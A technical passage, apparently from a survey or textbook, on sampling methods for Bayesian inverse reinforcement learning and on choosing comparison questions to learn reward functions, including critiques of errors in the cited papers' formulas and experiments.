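Given the reward function R, each reward rₜ is easy to redraw, since it is 1 with probability R(sₜ) and 0 otherwise. R is harder to redraw because the person's choices are also evidence about it, and they enter through L, which has no convenient form. If the rewards were the only evidence, and k of n visits to state s had given a reward of 1, R(s) would follow a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution, which programs can draw from directly. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis therefore propose a new R from these Beta distributions and a new β from its prior, and use a Metropolis-Hastings step to account for L. They call this a hybrid Gibbs sampler.

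Suppose the sampler currently has R(s) = 0.25 for a state that the person visited eight times. For each visit, it draws a reward that is 1 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise. If it draws two rewards of 1, it then proposes a new R(s) from Beta(3, 7), which has a mean of 0.3.

### Checking the acceptance rule

The acceptance ratio follows from the Metropolis-Hastings formula. Let q(R, β) = P(R | r)e^(−β) be the density of the proposal. With the payments fixed, the target density is proportional to q(R, β)L(R, β), so the ratio is

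[q(R′, β′) L(R′, β′) q(R, β)] / [q(R, β) L(R, β) q(R′, β′)] = L(R′, β′) / L(R, β).

Everything cancels except the probability of the observed actions.

The algorithm printed by Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis instead divides L by the prior density of R and β before taking the ratio. The proposal already accounts for the prior, so this division removes the prior from the target distribution. In the experiments, the prior for R is flat, so the error affects only β, and the printed algorithm treats every positive β as equally likely a priori. For example, if β is 1 and the sampler proposes β = 2 with a reward that halves L, it should accept with probability 1/2. The printed ratio is 0.5 × e, or about 1.36, so the sampler would always accept.

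This can be a serious error. If a whole range of rewards makes each observed action the single best one, L approaches 1 as β grows. With a flat prior on β, the posterior then has an infinite integral, so the chain has no distribution to converge to. The printed version of the paper's plain Metropolis-Hastings sampler contains the same division. The text states the general formula and the proposal correctly, and together they give L(R′, β′)/L(R, β), so an implementation should follow the text. The paper doesn't say which version produced its results.

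### The hybrid sampler against the plain one

The plain sampler leaves out the rewards received at each step and proposes each new reward function R from its prior. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis compared the two samplers on randomly generated decision processes and mazes. In the random processes, each of four actions led to a different quarter of the states, with some overlap. In the mazes, a move succeeded with probability 0.7 and otherwise took the demonstrator to a random neighbouring square. They averaged results over 100 runs, each with 10,000 samples and a burn-in of 2,000 steps. The demonstrators followed the softmax rule that the samplers assume, so the test favoured both samplers.

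A policy's loss was the difference in value between it and the best policy under the true reward, summed over the states. Policies from the plain sampler lost significantly less than the demonstrator's own behaviour, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. Policies from the hybrid sampler fell between the two and didn't consistently beat the demonstrator. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis presume this is because the hybrid sampler also had to estimate the individual rewards the demonstrator received.

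That can't be the whole explanation, because the payments add no uncertainty about the reward. Nobody observes them, and the probabilities of all possible payment sequences sum to one whatever R is. The two samplers therefore have the same posterior over R and β, so they should give the same answer with long enough runs. The gap must come from the length of the runs or from the implementation.

Slow movement is a plausible cause. The sampler draws the payments from the current reward and proposes the next reward from those payments, so each proposal stays close to the current reward. Even if the sampler accepts every proposal, the correlation between successive values of R(s) is n/(n + 2) for a state with n visits, or 0.98 for 98 visits. The plain sampler can jump anywhere, although it will reject most jumps when the demonstration is long. Acceptance rates would show which effect was larger,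 but the paper doesn't report any.

The same experiments included a version of PolicyWalk that used an ordinary Metropolis-Hastings step in place of the grid walk. Its results depended most on its starting point. When Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis started it from the solution of Ng and Russell's linear program, it improved on that reward only slightly, and starting it from a draw from the prior generally gave worse results. They report that this method converged within 10,000 samples, but a converged chain no longer depends on where it started. Their version also used the constant-Z likelihood, which can produce separate peaks that trap a chain.

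### Several people in one data set

Demonstrations often come from more than one person. If some people steer the household robot carefully and others rush, a single reward fitted to all of them is a compromise that may not match anyone's. Fitting a separate reward to each person avoids this but leaves little data for each. The natural hidden variable here is each demonstration's group, with one reward per group.

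The observer usually doesn't know how many groups there are. A Dirichlet process is a prior that leaves the number open. It has a base distribution, from which each new group draws its reward weights, and a concentration α, which controls how readily new groups form. If there are M demonstrations and n_k of the others are in group k, the prior probability that a given demonstration belongs to group k is

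n_k / (M − 1 + α),

and the probability that it has a group of its own is α / (M − 1 + α). Statisticians call this the Chinese restaurant process, after a picture in which each customer joins a table with probability proportional to the number of people already there or else starts a new one. The order of arrival doesn't affect the probability of a seating plan, so a sampler can treat any demonstration as the last to arrive.

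In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012), Choi and Kim combine this prior with the softmax likelihood. Their sampler repeats two updates:

1. For each demonstration, reconsider its group, with the weights of every group held fixed.
2. For each group, move its weights, using only the demonstrations now in that group.

Suppose ten people each make five trips with the robot, with α = 1, β = 1 and γ = 0.9. Six are already in a careful group with weights (−1, −10), and three are in a hurried group with weights (−3, −2). The tenth person rushed on four trips and went carefully on one. For a possible new group, the sampler draws weights from the base distribution and gets (−1, −4), under which the two actions tie.

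| | Prior share | Probability of the five trips | Chance of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful group | 0.6 | 0.003 | 7% |
| Hurried group | 0.3 | 0.077 | 82% |
| New group | 0.1 | 0.031 | 11% |

The last column is the product of the other two, scaled to sum to one. The tenth person will probably join the hurried group even though the careful one is twice as large.

Choi and Kim don't compute the last column. They propose a group from the prior shares and accept it with probability

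min{1, P(trips | proposed group's weights) / P(trips | current group's weights)}.

The prior cancels for the same reason as in the hybrid sampler. If the tenth person is in the hurried group and the program proposes the careful group, it accepts about 4 per cent of the time.

For the weights, Choi and Kim use a Langevin step. If f(w) is the group's posterior density up to a constant, the proposal is

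w′ = w + (τ²/2)∇log f(w) + τε,

where ε is standard Gaussian noise and τ sets the step size. The gradient pushes the proposal towards more probable weights. Because w′ is then more likely to be proposed from w than the reverse, the Metropolis-Hastings ratio must keep its q terms.

### Drivers and video-game players

Choi and Kim mainly compared their method with one by Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, which alternates between grouping the demonstrations and fitting one reward per group, and which needs a maximum number of groups set in advance. The demonstrations came from three drivers on a simulated three-lane highway, each of whom supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. One driver preferred the left lane at high speed, another preferred the right lane at high speed, and the third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars.

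Over ten data sets, the Dirichlet process sampler found 3.1 to 3.3 groups on average, depending on the prior for the weights. Its F-score, which measures grouping accuracy up to a maximum of 1, was 0.98 to 0.99. Measured by the drivers' true rewards, the policies it learned lost about 0.35 in value, compared with 0.52 when Choi and Kim fitted each trajectory separately. The rival method lost 0.89 with a limit of six groups and 4.53 with the correct limit of three, because it often got stuck in a poor grouping.

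Pooling needs enough data to work. On an 8 × 8 grid with three reward functions, it gave little advantage over separate fits when each reward had only a few trajectories. The advantage appeared as the number of trajectories per reward grew towards twelve.

A third test used the game *Mario Bros*, with four players who differed in whether they collected coins and killed enemies. From 12 trajectories the sampler formed five groups. It put one of the coin collector's games in the expert's group, which Choi and Kim count as the only error. It also split the enemy killer's three games between two groups. The weight for killing an enemy was 1.00 in both groups, but the weight for collecting a coin was −1.00 in one and −0.42 in the other. The game was too large for the softmax likelihood, which requires a full model of the decision process, so Choi and Kim used another IRL method that needs only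 a simulator.

The samples also provide a prior for the next person's reward. After M demonstrations, that person has group k's reward with probability n_k/(M + α) and a new one with probability α/(M + α). With nine demonstrations and α = 1, the chance of a new reward is 10 per cent. Choi and Kim combine this prior with the person's own trajectory. On the highway task, this reduced the loss on new trajectories from 0.41 to about 0.31.

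Group numbers are arbitrary, so the hurried drivers might be group 1 in one sweep and group 3 in another. Averaging the weights of group 1 over a long run can therefore mix the weights of different drivers. A safer summary is the share of sweeps in which two demonstrations belong to the same group, because renumbering doesn't affect it.

### One person with several goals

One person can also want different things at different times. Someone who leaves home, visits three shops and returns may walk the same street in both directions, and no single reward on locations explains that well. Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, group individual actions rather than whole demonstrations. Each group has a reward function that is positive at a single state, the subgoal g, and zero everywhere else.

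With rewards this simple, both updates become exact Gibbs steps. Let z_i be the group of action a_i, taken in state s_i. Its full conditional is

P(z_i = j | everything else) ∝ n_j P(a_i | s_i, g_j),

with α in place of n_j for a new group, whose subgoal comes from the prior. The full conditional of a subgoal is

P(g_j = g | everything else) ∝ P(g) Π P(a_i | s_i, g),

where the product runs over the actions in group j. Michini and How only allow subgoals at states the demonstrator visited, so the second formula covers a short list. The program can solve the decision process once for each state on the list and never again. The price is that if someone interrupts the demonstrator before they arrive, the true destination isn't on the list.

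The second formula has a product where the paper prints a sum. The model treats the actions as independent once the subgoal is known, so their probabilities should multiply. If each of ten actions has probability 0.9 under one subgoal and 0.6 under another, a sum favours the first subgoal by 1.5 to 1, while the product favours it by 58 to 1. With a sum, more data of the same kind would never make the sampler more certain.

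Michini and How tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid where the demonstrator headed for three subgoals in turn. The number of wrongly predicted actions, averaged over 25 runs, reached its minimum after about 40 iterations. After 100 iterations the subgoals were in the right places, but some ambiguous actions had not settled into one group. They don't need to, because a correct sampler will keep moving an action between two groups if it leads equally well towards both subgoals.

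In another test, a single reward generated all the demonstrations, which suited the older methods, but the subgoal sampler matched their accuracy. It took 15.3 seconds to solve the decision processes at the start and 0.21 seconds per iteration, while Ramachandran and Amir's method took 0.56 seconds to start and 3.27 seconds per iteration. The subgoal sampler reached its lowest error within 20 iterations and Ramachandran and Amir's method at roughly 100, so the total times were about 20 seconds and five and a half minutes. Michini and How warn that they hadn't optimised any of the programs for speed. The subgoal sampler also found all four subgoals on a loop that ended where it began, while the three single-reward methods never converged.

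They also prove that the most frequent combination of groups and subgoals in the samples converges to the most probable one. The proof requires every full conditional to be positive and does not establish how long convergence takes. They then predict actions from that combination alone, which discards the uncertainty represented by the samples.

The model ignores the order of the actions, so it can't learn that the bakery usually comes before the café. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues, 2018) uses Gibbs sampling in a later subgoal model for intentions that change over time.

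### Constraints that hold for part of a task

A subgoal specifies where to go but not how to get there. For example, a robot passing a clamp along a pipe must keep the clamp centred on the pipe, but only once it reaches the pipe. In *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Park, Noseworthy and colleagues give each group a subgoal and a set of local constraints. Each constraint keeps a feature, such as the distance from the pipe's centre, close to its average value within the group.

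Park and colleagues' sampler redraws the groups and then redraws each group's subgoal and constraints together as a block. There are very many possible combinations of constraints, so they allow only two choices for each group, applying either all the constraints consistent with the data or none. Their formula for the block again uses a sum where it should use a product.

Each method learned from one demonstration with a straight pipe and was then tested from 100 random starting positions on each of four pipes. With subgoals alone, the robot succeeded every time on the straight pipe and never on the three curved ones, whether the sampler had found 3 subgoals or 17. With constraints, it succeeded at least 95 times out of 100 on every pipe. The subgoals were places to visit in the original pipe, so they didn't fit the curved ones, but the constraint to stay centred still applied.

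### Correct groups with the wrong rewards

In *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling*, Katupilla and Lakshminath (2026) returned to Choi and Kim's problem and asked whether several processors could share the work. They used a 10 × 10 grid containing coloured objects, with 16 features recording which colours were nearest. One type of expert liked red and disliked blue, and the other had the opposite tastes. Each type supplied ten trajectories of 20 steps.

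With one processor and 500 sweeps, the sampler finished with two groups and every trajectory in the right one, an adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1. The ARI is 1 for perfect agreement with the true groups and about 0 for a random grouping. After 300 sweeps with the same settings, a run from a tuning experiment had three groups and an ARI of 0.458. Lowering α from 5 to 3 or 1 gave the same wrong grouping. Katupilla and Lakshminath conclude that the chain needs more sweeps to escape this grouping. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that the main run reached two groups by about sweep 250, unless the two runs behaved very differently.

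Such a chain gets stuck because the sampler moves one trajectory at a time. To merge two groups that should be one, it has to move the members across individually. To split a group, it has to start a new one with 16 weights drawn at random from the prior, and these rarely fit any trajectory. The answer looked stable at 300 sweeps, so an observer who stopped there would have had no reason to doubt it. Katupilla and Lakshminath suggest adding moves that split or merge whole groups.

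Even the perfect grouping came with poor rewards. The study scales each weight vector to length 1 and reports an average distance of 1.355 between the true weights and the nearest recovered ones. For two unit vectors u and v,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ,

so a distance of 1.355 means a cosine of 1 − 1.355²/2, or about 0.08. (Because 1.355 is an average over the two types, the average cosine can only be equal to this or lower.) Identical directions have a cosine of 1 and perpendicular ones have a cosine of 0. Two random directions in 16 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.25 of zero, so by this measure the recovered weights were no better than guesses. A single reward fitted to everyone by the maximum-entropy method had an error of 1.194, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.29 with the nearer of the two true rewards. The study also says that the sampler accurately recovered the weights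 on red and blue and left the other 14 near zero. That description can't be right if the error is 1.355.

Part of the error was unavoidable because the default grid contained no blue objects, so the trajectories held no information about how much anyone liked blue. The step size probably also contributed. Each sweep proposed changing every weight by about 0.01, so 500 accepted proposals would typically move a weight by only 0.22, while the prior had a standard deviation of 1. But larger steps didn't help in the 300-sweep runs, where the error was 1.097 with steps of 0.1 and 1.054 with steps of 0.01.

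Grouping people is easier than finding their rewards. To separate two kinds of people, the sampler only needs weights that make each kind's behaviour more probable in its own group than in the other, and many wrong weights do this.

With a third type of expert, who liked black objects, the ARI fell to 0.58. Katupilla and Lakshminath suspected that colours missing from the grid were the cause. They searched 20 random grids for one that contained red, blue and black, and found only one, on which the ARI was 0.48. They conclude that the experts behaved too similarly to tell apart. That may be true, but the only other explanation they ruled out was the choice of α. Their account is also inconsistent, since they report that every run correctly found three groups but also that the chain held three groups only briefly on the second grid. Longer runs from several starting points would help to distinguish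 overlapping behaviour from slow mixing.

### Splitting the work between processors

For the parallel version, Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the trajectories among several workers, let each run a sweep on its own share, and merged the results after every sweep. With 100 sweeps and two true groups, they obtained these results:

| Workers | Speed-up | ARI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 2.76 | 0.905 |
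| 4 | 4.24 | 0.457 |
| 8 | 4.79 | 0.140 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 0.035 |

Eight workers finished nearly five times as fast, but their grouping was close to random. Katupilla and Lakshminath trace this to the merge. The program merges groups from different workers only if all their weights agree to within one millionth. Workers change weights by about 0.01 at a time, so one accepted move is enough to split a group in two. With 16 workers, the program produced 16 to 18 groups.

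The study proposes that one process update all the weights and send them to the workers. This would also fix another error, since each worker currently tests new weights against only its own trajectories and ignores the rest of the group. The sampler still wouldn't be exact. The study claims that the group labels can be updated simultaneously because they are independent given the weights, but in its own update rule, a trajectory's chance of joining a group depends on how many others are in it. A sampler can remove this dependence by drawing each group's share of the population as an extra variable, because the labels are independent given both the shares and the weights.

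### Behaviour out of sight

The hidden variable can also be part of the demonstration. In *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*, Bogert and Doshi (2017) consider a robot that watches two others patrol a hallway and must slip past them. It sees only part of the hallway. If it ignores what it can't see, it may never learn that the patrollers tend to turn round at the far end.

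Their method is expectation-maximization, which alternates two steps. The first uses the current reward weights to fill in the missing states and actions many times by Gibbs sampling, then averages the feature totals of the completed trajectories. The second finds the weights that best match those averages. The method samples the hidden states and actions, but each round ends with a single weight vector, so it doesn't produce a posterior over rewards. To get one, a programmer could replace the second step with a random draw of the weights given one completed trajectory.

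Filling in a path one variable at a time is slow because a robot can't jump, so its positions just before and after a hidden moment leave few choices for that moment. Bogert and Doshi therefore redraw variables in blocks. They ran 230 simulations for each setting. When most of the hallway was out of view, the most accurate scheme redrew one robot's state and action at one time step together. Larger blocks, covering both robots or three time steps, took so long that many runs reached the 25-minute limit. They also restart the sampler repeatedly and average the results, because they can't guarantee that a single chain converges.

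*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (Shahryari and Doshi, 2017) applies the same approach to a robot that mostly hears the patroller. Loudness falls with the square of the distance, so a change in volume helps indicate the patroller's position and movement. Gibbs sampling samples the states and actions that the sound leaves uncertain, and the method again returns one set of reward weights.

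## Sampling from answers to comparison questions

Comparison questions are useful when a task is hard to demonstrate. Few people can steer a robot arm with seven joints, but almost anyone can watch two recordings of the arm and pick the better one. The answers also suit a Gibbs sampler better than demonstrations do. Both recordings exist before the person answers, so their features don't depend on the reward. The likelihood therefore contains no Q*, and the sampler never has to solve a decision process. With a linear reward and a Gaussian prior, the posterior then has a single peak.

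### The logistic answer model

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup across a desk, and the person cares about two features of its path: how fast it moves and how far it stays from a laptop. A path A has reward w·φ(A), where φ(A) lists the feature totals along the path. The logistic answer model gives the probability that the person prefers A to B as

P(A over B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ(A) − φ(B)))).

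This is the softmax demonstrator with β = 1, choosing between two options. If the two paths have equal rewards, the person chooses at random. A reward gap of 1 raises the chance of picking the better path to 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. As the gaps grow without limit, the model approaches the earlier case, in which error-free answers gave half-spaces.

For question j, let ψⱼ be the features of the chosen path minus those of the rejected one. If the answers are independent given w, their probabilities multiply. With a Gaussian prior of mean 0 and variance σ² on each weight, the posterior is

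P(w | answers) ∝ exp(−‖w‖²/2σ²) Π 1/(1 + exp(−w·ψⱼ)).

The logarithm of this expression is a sum of concave terms. The prior contributes a quadratic that opens downwards. Each answer contributes −log(1 + exp(−x)) with x = w·ψⱼ, which is concave in w because it is concave in x and x is linear in w. The posterior is therefore log-concave. A concave function stays concave along any straight line, so the full conditional of each weight is log-concave too. The separate peaks in the bakery and café example came from the maximum inside Q*, and a comparison between two fixed paths has no such maximum.

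### Drawing one weight at a time

With the other weights fixed, let cⱼ be their contribution to w·ψⱼ. The full conditional of wᵢ is

P(wᵢ | other weights, answers) ∝ exp(−wᵢ²/2σ²) Π 1/(1 + exp(−cⱼ − ψⱼᵢwᵢ)).

This isn't a standard distribution, but a program can sample from it using only its height at chosen points.

Slice sampling picks a random height under the curve at the current value, then picks a new value at random from those where the curve is above that height. Suppose σ = 1 and the person has answered one question, choosing a slower path with more clearance, so that ψ = (−0.6, 0.8). The current weights are 1 for speed and 0 for clearance. The full conditional of the clearance weight w₂ is proportional to exp(−w₂²/2)/(1 + exp(0.6 − 0.8w₂)), which is 0.354 at w₂ = 0. The sampler draws a height uniformly between 0 and 0.354, say 0.2. The curve is above 0.2 for w₂ between about −0.65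 and 1.54, so the sampler draws the new w₂ uniformly from that interval.

In practice, the program places an interval at random around the current value and extends it until both ends lie outside the slice, rather than solving for the ends of the slice. It then draws points from the interval until one falls inside the slice, shortening the interval after each miss. Because the curve has a single peak, the slice is one unbroken interval, so there is no second piece for the search to miss.

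Adaptive rejection sampling uses the concavity of the log density. Any tangent to a concave curve lies on or above it, so a few tangents give an upper bound on the log density. The exponential of this bound is an envelope over the density, made of exponential pieces that are easy to sample. The program draws a candidate from the envelope and accepts it with probability equal to the density divided by the envelope's height at that point. If it rejects the candidate, it adds a tangent there, which lowers the envelope for the next attempt. The accepted value is an exact draw from the full conditional and, unlike a slice-sampling draw, doesn't depend on the current value of the weight.

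### Fifty answers and five weights

The contraction theorem that Ascolani, Lavenant and Zanella proved needs the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the negative log-posterior. In a direction u of length 1, that curvature is

1/σ² + Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)(u·ψⱼ)²,

where pⱼ is the probability of answer j under the weights w. It is never below 1/σ². Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, n answers with feature differences no longer than d add at most nd²/4. Therefore

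κ ≤ 1 + σ²nd²/4.

Fifty answers with differences of length 1 and a prior variance of 1 give κ ≤ 13.5. With five weights, each exact update multiplies the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the posterior by at most 1 − 1/(13.5 × 5), or about 0.985. About 310 updates, or 62 per weight, therefore guarantee a hundredfold reduction. If the starting distribution gives no region more than twice its posterior probability, about 240 updates guarantee a total variation distance below 0.1. Even if each update evaluates the full conditional ten times, a computer can calculate the roughly 155,000 logistic terms needed for 310 updates in a fraction of a second.

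The bound reaches 13.5 only if every question tests the same combination of features. If the questions cover the five directions evenly, κ is at most 3.5.

But the low figure also depends on assuming that people answer unreliably. With σ = 1 and differences of length 1, a person drawn from the prior picks the path that fits their weights only about 67 per cent of the time. With σ = 5, they pick it about 90 per cent of the time, but the bound on κ rises to 313.5 and the hundredfold reduction takes about 7,200 updates. That is still quick, but the guarantee weakens as the assumed answers become more reliable, as it did with the softened edge of the wedge.

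### Asking the question that removes most volume

A program can learn from fewer answers if it chooses the questions itself instead of being given them. Stanford ILIAD's *Batch-Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) notes that finding the best questions is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known. Most programs therefore pick one question at a time and update the posterior with the answer before picking the next.

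Posterior samples make it practical to choose each question. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used the logistic likelihood and drew weights from the log-concave posterior with a Metropolis sampler. Their program then looked for the question whose answer should remove the most volume from the space of possible weights. It constructed two continuous trajectories that obeyed the system's dynamics, rather than choosing from a stored list of recordings. The scenes could contain other moving cars.

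In simulated driving, this approach learned the true reward faster than methods that chose questions passively or didn't construct their own questions. Sadigh and colleagues also tested it with people and proved a bound on the number of questions.

"Volume" needs care when answers are noisy, because no reward is ever ruled out completely. Give each of M sampled rewards a weight of 1/M, and multiply that weight by the probability the reward assigns to the person's answer. The removed volume is the total weight lost. Let p̄ be the average probability of answer A over the samples. Then A removes 1 − p̄ and B removes p̄, so the expected removal is

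p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)².

This is largest when p̄ is one half. A criterion that depends only on p̄ gives high scores to questions whose answers the program can't predict, whether because the sampled rewards disagree or because the person would have to guess.

### Why this can lead to hard questions

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, showed that the second case is a serious problem. If the robot shows the same trajectory twice, every sampled reward gives each answer a probability of one half. Either answer halves every weight, so half of the volume disappears, and no question with two options can be expected to remove more. Yet the proportions among the rewards are exactly what they were before, and the program has learned nothing. (The theorem is correct, but one line of its printed proof averages squared probabilities where it should square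 the averages.)

Bıyık and colleagues explain that the method had worked in practice because the optimisation problem has many local optima, and search programs usually stop at one of them instead of reaching the useless global optimum.

Even when the two trajectories differ, they may be too similar to judge. In their example, a robot is learning how fast a person would like it to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the person's ideal. A choice between 4.9 and 5.1 splits the possibilities in half. But if the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the ideal, the person has at most a 55 per cent chance of picking the speed they prefer under the logistic model. A choice between 2 and 8 splits the possibilities in the same place, and volume removal scores the two questions equally, even though most people would answer the second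 easily.

The theoretical guarantee for asking one question at a time doesn't help, because it measures success by the volume removed. Ten identical pairs would remove an expected 99.9 per cent of the volume.

### Counting information instead

Bıyık and colleagues propose choosing the question with the largest information gain, the expected reduction in the program's uncertainty about the weights. For two options, let pₘ be the probability of answer A under sampled reward m, and let H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) be the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p. The gain is

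H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ).

The first term measures how uncertain the program is about the answer. The second measures how uncertain the person would be, averaged over the sampled rewards. A good question has a high first term and a low second one. If the two trajectories are identical, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

Four samples are enough to compare the criteria. Suppose the posterior samples for the cup-carrying arm, written as (speed, clearance), are (4, 1), (3, 2), (2, 3) and (1, 4). Path A is at least as fast as path B but no further from the laptop.

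| Features of A minus features of B | Chance of choosing A under each sample | Volume removed | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| (0.1, −0.1) | 0.57, 0.52, 0.48, 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| (1, −1) | 0.95, 0.73, 0.27, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| (3, −2) | 1.00, 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

Volume removal gives the first three questions the same score and ranks the fourth last, while information gain ranks the fourth question first. For that question, the program's uncertainty about the answer is 0.954 bits and the person's average uncertainty is 0.279 bits. If the person chooses A, the probabilities of the four samples change from 25 per cent each to 40, 40, 20 and 0.3 per cent.

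Information gain and volume removal take about the same amount of computation. In simulations, information gain led to faster learning, and in a study with a Fetch robot, a mobile machine with one arm, people reported that the questions chosen by information gain were easier. Bıyık and colleagues also stop asking when the expected information gain no longer outweighs the burden of another question.

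They also prove a guarantee for choosing one question at a time. The program gets within a fraction ε of the information in the best sequence if it asks log(1/ε) times as many questions, or about three times as many to get 95 per cent of that information. The proof relies on a result about sets of questions fixed in advance, so it doesn't directly cover a program that adapts each question to the previous answers.

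Choosing questions by information gain works only as well as the model of how people answer them. In the logistic model, doubling every feature difference makes a question easier to answer, so the criterion favours extreme contrasts. But a real person may find it hard to weigh a much faster path against a much riskier one, and the logistic model doesn't account for this difficulty.

Another objection is that the program may learn things that don affect its behaviour. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites work that shows criteria based on uncertainty about the reward's parameters can be suboptimal and proposes choosing questions by regret instead. If the arm can follow only two paths and the samples (4, 1) and (3, 2) both favour the faster one, an answer that separates those samples won't change which path the arm takes. A similar argument has led to choosing demonstrations based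 on risk.

### Searching a fixed sample of rewards

Sadigh's and Bıyık's methods repeatedly sample from the posterior as it changes. A program can instead draw one large sample from the prior and use its questions to search that sample. Melo and Lopes (2013) do this in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with questions about the right action in a given state. The same idea works for comparisons if each pair of trajectories is treated as a state and the two possible answers as actions.

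The program first solves the decision process for every sampled reward and records the best action in each state. For each action in a state, it then adds up the current probabilities of the rewards under which that action is best. It next asks about the state whose highest total is the smallest. After the answer, it multiplies the probability of each reward by γ̂ if the reward's best action in that state matches the answer, and otherwise by a smaller number β̂, the assumed chance of each wrong action.

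Under certain conditions, the chance that the program's top choice is wrong after t questions is at most N(1 − λ)ᵗ, where N is the number of distinct sampled rewards. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it therefore needs no more than

(1/λ) log(N/δ)

questions. The rate λ depends on how reliable the answers are and how well the available questions divide the rewards. Suppose there are two actions, the person errs 5 per cent of the time, the program assumes 10 per cent, and the questions divide the rewards well. Then λ is 0.11. Finding the right reward among 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 90 questions, and finding it among a million takes about 150. With error-free answers and perfect halving, the figures would be 10 and 20.

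The guarantee assumes that the sample contains a reward with the same best actions as the person's. It also requires the questions to form a chain in which only one sampled reward implies different answers to neighbouring questions. Melo and Lopes point out that this condition fails if every possible policy is best under one of the rewards. An answer about one state then reveals nothing about the others, and choosing questions carefully hardly helps. If several actions can tie for best, the rate can fall to zero.

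Melo and Lopes draw rewards from the prior and then set each reward's starting probability in proportion to its prior density. This counts the prior twice unless it is uniform. An implementation should instead give the sampled rewards equal starting probabilities.

For comparisons, binary search has the same weakness as volume removal. In the table, the questions (0.1, −0.1) and (1, −1) both split the votes two against two. A vote shows which path scores higher under a reward function but not by how much, and the assumed error rate doesn't depend on the size of the difference.

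### Cutting through the centre of a polytope

Two methods from 2026 choose questions without sampling from a posterior. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes a process for non-experts. The designer first lists the objectives behind a task and finds measurable outcomes for each. An algorithm then uses a causal diagram of these outcomes to pick a low-cost subset. The last step finds the weights by asking comparison questions.

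This step treats each answer as exact, so the admissible weights always form a polytope, starting from a box. The program computes a centre of the polytope and constructs a pair of trajectories that have equal rewards under the weights at the centre. The plane dividing the two answers passes through the centre, so either answer cuts off a substantial part of the set. The analytic centre is the point that maximises the sum of the logarithms of the slacks, which keeps it away from every wall. The alternative, the volumetric centre, removes more volume per question and has a better bound on its running time, but Shi and Knox expect the analytic centre to be good enough in most cases because there are usually only a few weights.

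The trajectories are synthetic, so the questions can cover any trade-off, and the numbers in them can be rounded to make them easier to read. With n weights, a starting box of radius R and a tolerance ε, the number of questions is of order n log(nR/ε). For five weights, a radius of 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, that expression is about 31 with natural logarithms, which must be multiplied by an unknown constant factor. The paper contains no experiments, so there is no measured number to compare with this.

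Shi and Knox present it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict. Every plane passes through the inside of the current set, so some weights remain whichever answer the person gives. But the method therefore can't detect mistakes. Even random answers would produce a small, consistent polytope. With a fixed list of questions, wrong answers can at least contradict one another, as in the pans and shirts example.

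Errors are also most likely near the end. Each question compares trajectories that score equally under the weights at the centre of the set. As the set shrinks, the person's true weights lie closer to the centre, so the trajectories are harder for the person to tell apart. The program can compensate by exaggerating the difference between them, but only within a range the person can make sense of.

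The direction of the cuts also matters. The centre fixes one point on the cutting plane, but many planes pass through that point, and the paper doesn't specify which to use. If every question traded speed against clearance, the set would become very thin while the weight on a third feature stayed unknown. An implementation should track the set's longest dimension as well as its volume. It could also run a coordinate sampler on the final polytope to see how much the remaining weights differ, since Shi and Knox's method returns the whole region along with a single answer.

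### Asking about imagined trajectories

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) also invent their trajectories in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, and they test the results. Their method, EARS, starts with a structured conversation between two copies of a large language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator. The conversation produces a small set of features, such as the share of the population in critical condition during a pandemic, and a rough guess at the range of each. An invented trajectory is a random value for each feature within its range, and it may be physically impossible.

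In each round, the program generates many imagined trajectories and uses the pair with the most disagreement for the comparison question. The trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features, which should make them easier to compare. EARS measures disagreement in two ways, depending on the assumed answers.

If the answers are error-free, the program keeps the full set of consistent weights and solves two linear programs for each pair to find the lowest and highest values of w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) over the set. If one is negative and the other positive, some consistent weights give A the higher reward and others give B the higher reward, and the score is the distance between the two values. Otherwise, the score is zero. Applied only to the four samples in the table, this rule gives scores of 0, 0.6, 6 and 15, the same order as information gain. But because the score depends only on the two extremes,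 a question can score highest because of a small part of the set, even if nearly all the consistent rewards give the same answer.

If the answers are noisy, EARS trains an ensemble of ten neural networks on them and queries the pair for which the networks' predicted probabilities vary most. It then fits a single linear reward to all the answers. The ten networks serve the same purpose as the posterior samples in Sadigh's method, but they are not guaranteed to be distributed according to the posterior.

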